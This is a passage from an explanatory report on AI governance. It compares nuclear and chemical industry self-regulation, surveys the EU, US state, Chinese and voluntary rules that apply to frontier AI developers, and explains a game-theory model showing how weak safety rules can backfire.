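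INPO needed more than persuasion to succeed. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the government closed the plant because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about the company's management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Members assessed themselves | Outside teams visit every plant |
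| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association had not used | Pressure from other chief executives and letters to the board |
| Insurers | No regular use of the results | Grades affect premiums |
| Government | Could punish breaches of the law, but not of the codes | Can close an unsafe plant |
| Competition between members | Often direct | Limited, because most sold power in separate regions |

The comparison suggests that inspection with consequences matters more than a promise to follow good practice, but two industries are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most. The last row is a reason to be cautious about applying the comparison to AI. A nuclear company could help another run its reactor safely without losing customers to it, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell to the same people.

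### The rules that AI developers face

| Rule or plan | Main demands | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Document models, and assess and reduce severe risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
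| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Due to start in January 2027 |
| China's rules on generative AI | Test and register public chatbots, and label AI output | Fines or suspension of the service | In force, with labelling since September 2025 |
| White House accord | Internal controls and independent audits | None | Signed in September 2026 |
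| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Common rules for tests, incident reports and auditors | Not announced | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |

#### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. A developer can meet them by following a code that independent experts drafted. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

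For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also order a developer to withdraw a model (高, 2026).

These fines are large enough to affect a developer's decisions. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, so the expected fine would exceed a $6 million saving even if the chance of getting caught were only slightly above 1%. California's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation would be smaller than that saving even if the penalty were certain.

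The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The compliance firm Nemko Digital says the questions covered protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, and whether developers follow up on the evaluators' recommendations. Outsiders have struggled to observe these practices, so the answers could give regulators the first good record of how widely developers use them.

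The Office may struggle to check what it receives. The enforcement team it introduced in July has 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*), or about one for each company that received a request. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A regulation published on EUR-Lex also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

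#### California, New York and a federal override

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. Its threshold may soon be outdated, because a developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less computing could fall outside the law.

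Requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to that model.

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to a result standard. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

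The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but the order can't repeal them. At the end of September 2026, Congress was still at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal AI legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

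#### China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register chatbots that could influence public opinion, and to assess their security, before offering them to the public. Since September 2025, it has also required companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. In many cases the label must be visible to users, and the file must also carry a hidden record of its origin.

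Some of these rules protect the government from criticism rather than people from harm. They forbid questions that might undermine the political system, alongside questions about violence and discrimination. A high refusal rate therefore shows that a developer can control its model, but not that the model is safe in the sense a safety researcher in another country would mean.

#### The White House accord

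In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power, and accept independent evaluations. At each company, a board committee is supposed to review reports on the company's controls. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

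The newest pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, has a similar weakness, because rivals cannot rely on a developer's promises unless someone checks that it keeps them. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December) describes the principles, which came out of a meeting with King Charles III. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed.

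#### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to create a standards body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies wanted to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

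Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted to work with the government. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Report: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with AI safety organisation, to start as early as the end of this year"). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

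Under the plan, the Authority would support outside tests before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify what developers must do to keep their earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided on the terms of membership, or on whether the Authority should run tests itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models.

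### Have the rules changed what developers do?

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated more detailed safety frameworks as EU and US compliance deadlines approached. But some of the frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

Part of the change was in documentation. OpenAI published a separate "Frontier Governance Framework", which explains how its safety and security practices match the EU code and other legal requirements. Such a document helps regulators, but a developer can write one without changing how it trains or protects its models.

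Signing the EU code does not predict a good grade in the institute's index. Mistral signed the whole code and came last, while Meta did not sign and was the only developer whose grade rose. This is weak evidence against the code, because the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could impose fines. The index also counts published frameworks, whereas the code requires developers of the most advanced models to send a framework to the AI Office but does not always require them to publish it in full.

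According to the institute, the ratings of three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, largely reflect China's regulatory environment and not the companies' own leadership on safety. Yet DeepSeek scored only about half as much as the other two under the same national rules. Regulation may have set a minimum that some companies exceeded, although the institute's reviewers did not measure the effect of the rules separately.

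Watermarking is a more interesting test because it spread slowly when it was voluntary. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required developers to mark AI-generated content in a way that other software can detect, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. More than 180 organisations signed a related code of practice. One of them, OpenAI, now uses Google's SynthID watermark alongside records of origin and has extended marking to audio, according to 高. It plans to cover text later, as standards mature.

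The timing fits the theory that a binding rule can spread a method that mainly benefits outsiders. But China's labelling rules had started a year earlier, and California had scheduled its own marking law for the same day as the EU's. OpenAI might also have adopted SynthID even without these rules, as its image and audio tools became more convincing.

A before-and-after comparison can show whether a practice changed around the time a rule was introduced, but not what developers would have done without the rule. Companies may also act well before a deadline, so a rule can look ineffective if researchers only count changes made after it takes effect. The EU's rules apply to any developer that sells there, so almost no leading company can serve as an unregulated comparison.

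Researchers could learn more by comparing practices that a law covers with similar ones that it does not, much as Moscona compared crops that gained patent protection with crops that already had natural protection. If developers improved their incident reports in 2026 but not their unregulated practices, the law would be a more likely cause than a general rise in concern about safety. But there are so few developers that one company's decision could change the result.

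Access to information may be the first clear effect of enforcement. In March 2026 an EU official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). IAPP, a privacy and AI governance association, quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission's August enforcement powers would secure access to Anthropic's Mythos model if necessary. The Commission no longer depends on developers' goodwill, but it still needs staff who can judge the information developers provide.

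### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a minimum standard can do harm even if companies already meet it. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, such as a medical software company, adapts and sells it. Each can pay to add safety, and they share the revenue.

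Invented units make their basic example easier to follow. Suppose each point of safety in the final product brings in $1 million, which the two companies split equally. Adding x points costs a company (x²/100) million dollars, so 10 points cost $1 million and 50 points cost $25 million. The companies also earn money from the product's performance, which the rule does not affect in this example.

1. Without a rule, each company adds points until the next one costs more than the half million dollars it brings that company. Each stops at 25, so the product has 50 points. Each company receives $25 million, spends $6.25 million and keeps $18.75 million.
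2. A regulator then requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 40 points. The existing product already passes.
3. The developer realises that the specialist must now reach 40 points whatever happens. If the developer adds nothing, it still receives half of $40 million, or $20 million, and spends nothing.
4. Since $20 million is more than $18.75 million, the developer stops working on safety. The specialist does all 40 points by itself and goes no further, because another point would cost it more than it earns.

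The product's safety has fallen from 50 points to 40 because of a rule meant to raise it.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit from safety ($ million) | Specialist's profit from safety ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Product must reach 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 30 | −6 |
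| Developer must add 50, and product must reach 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

In this example, a minimum between 37.5 and 50 points lowers safety. Below 37.5 the developer earns more by carrying on as before, and above 50 the rule does what the regulator intended. With a minimum of 60, the specialist loses money on safety but earns enough from performance to stay in business.

The last row shows the paper's more hopeful result: both companies earn more when a strict rule applies to both than when there is no rule, because each benefits from the other's safety work but would not do as much voluntarily. A small duty on the developer would not be enough, because if it had to add only 5 points, it would add exactly 5 and leave the other 35 to the specialist. In the paper, a rule that applies only to the developer never backfires.

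#### What the model assumes

Laufer and colleagues proved that a harmful weak rule exists whenever costs rise in roughly this way and each company would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. They also simulated 49,686 games with different rules and ways of sharing revenue. Letting the companies negotiate their shares did not remove the problem.

Other assumptions matter more in practice. The proofs hold only if the developer knows the rule before it acts and everyone obeys it. Safety must also be a single quantity that the specialist can add to but never reduce, although retraining a real model can weaken its safeguards. The proofs cover only one developer and one specialist, so they leave out competition. A developer whose rivals offered a safer model to build on might lose customers by cutting its own safety work.

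The specialist must also be able to do the work that the developer leaves undone. A medical software company can add a filter to a chatbot, but it cannot filter the developer's pre-training data or protect the model's weights from theft. The developer is less able to leave these tasks to the specialist, because the specialist could not meet the standard without the developer's help and would give up the product.

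SB 53 and the EU's code apply to model developers, so on their own they are unlikely to backfire in this way. The greater risk comes from rules on particular uses of AI, such as the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, the first of which the EU has postponed until December 2027. If those rules are weak and the duties on model developers are even weaker, developers could leave more of the safety work to companies that are less able to do it.

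### Should developers write their own rules?

Defenders of self-regulation argue that the people who build a model know best how it fails. Trump made a similar argument when he said that the models are complex and hard for outsiders "to get into". Developers can also revise a standard in weeks and apply it in every country where they operate, while Congress has spent years without agreeing on a general AI law. A detailed statute might keep requiring a method after engineers have improved on it. INPO shows that an industry can inspect itself seriously when its members believe that one company's accident could ruin them all.

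Critics reply that developers will write rules they can comfortably meet. Leading companies have loosened their pledges to pause as competition has grown. According to company emails that *The New York Times* described in September, OpenAI executives pushed for faster testing months before the Hugging Face attack, while staff concerns about security went unheeded. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

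Some people in the industry worry about who would control the standards. 李 reports fears that the Authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open-source models. If the rules required an expensive audit for every release, OpenAI could afford it more easily than a small company. 李 also quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations mainly to answer public concern.

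Both sides have a point, but the record of Responsible Care makes it hard to trust a scheme without inspections and penalties. The Authority's plan to certify auditors could provide the inspections. An insurer could then offer lower premiums to developers that pass, as the nuclear industry's insurer does. A court could also use the standards to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

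*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modelled the Authority on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, but have not explained how it would enforce its rules. US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine its members or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves most changes to its rules. AI developers have no such duty to join the Authority, so a company that disliked its standards could stay out.
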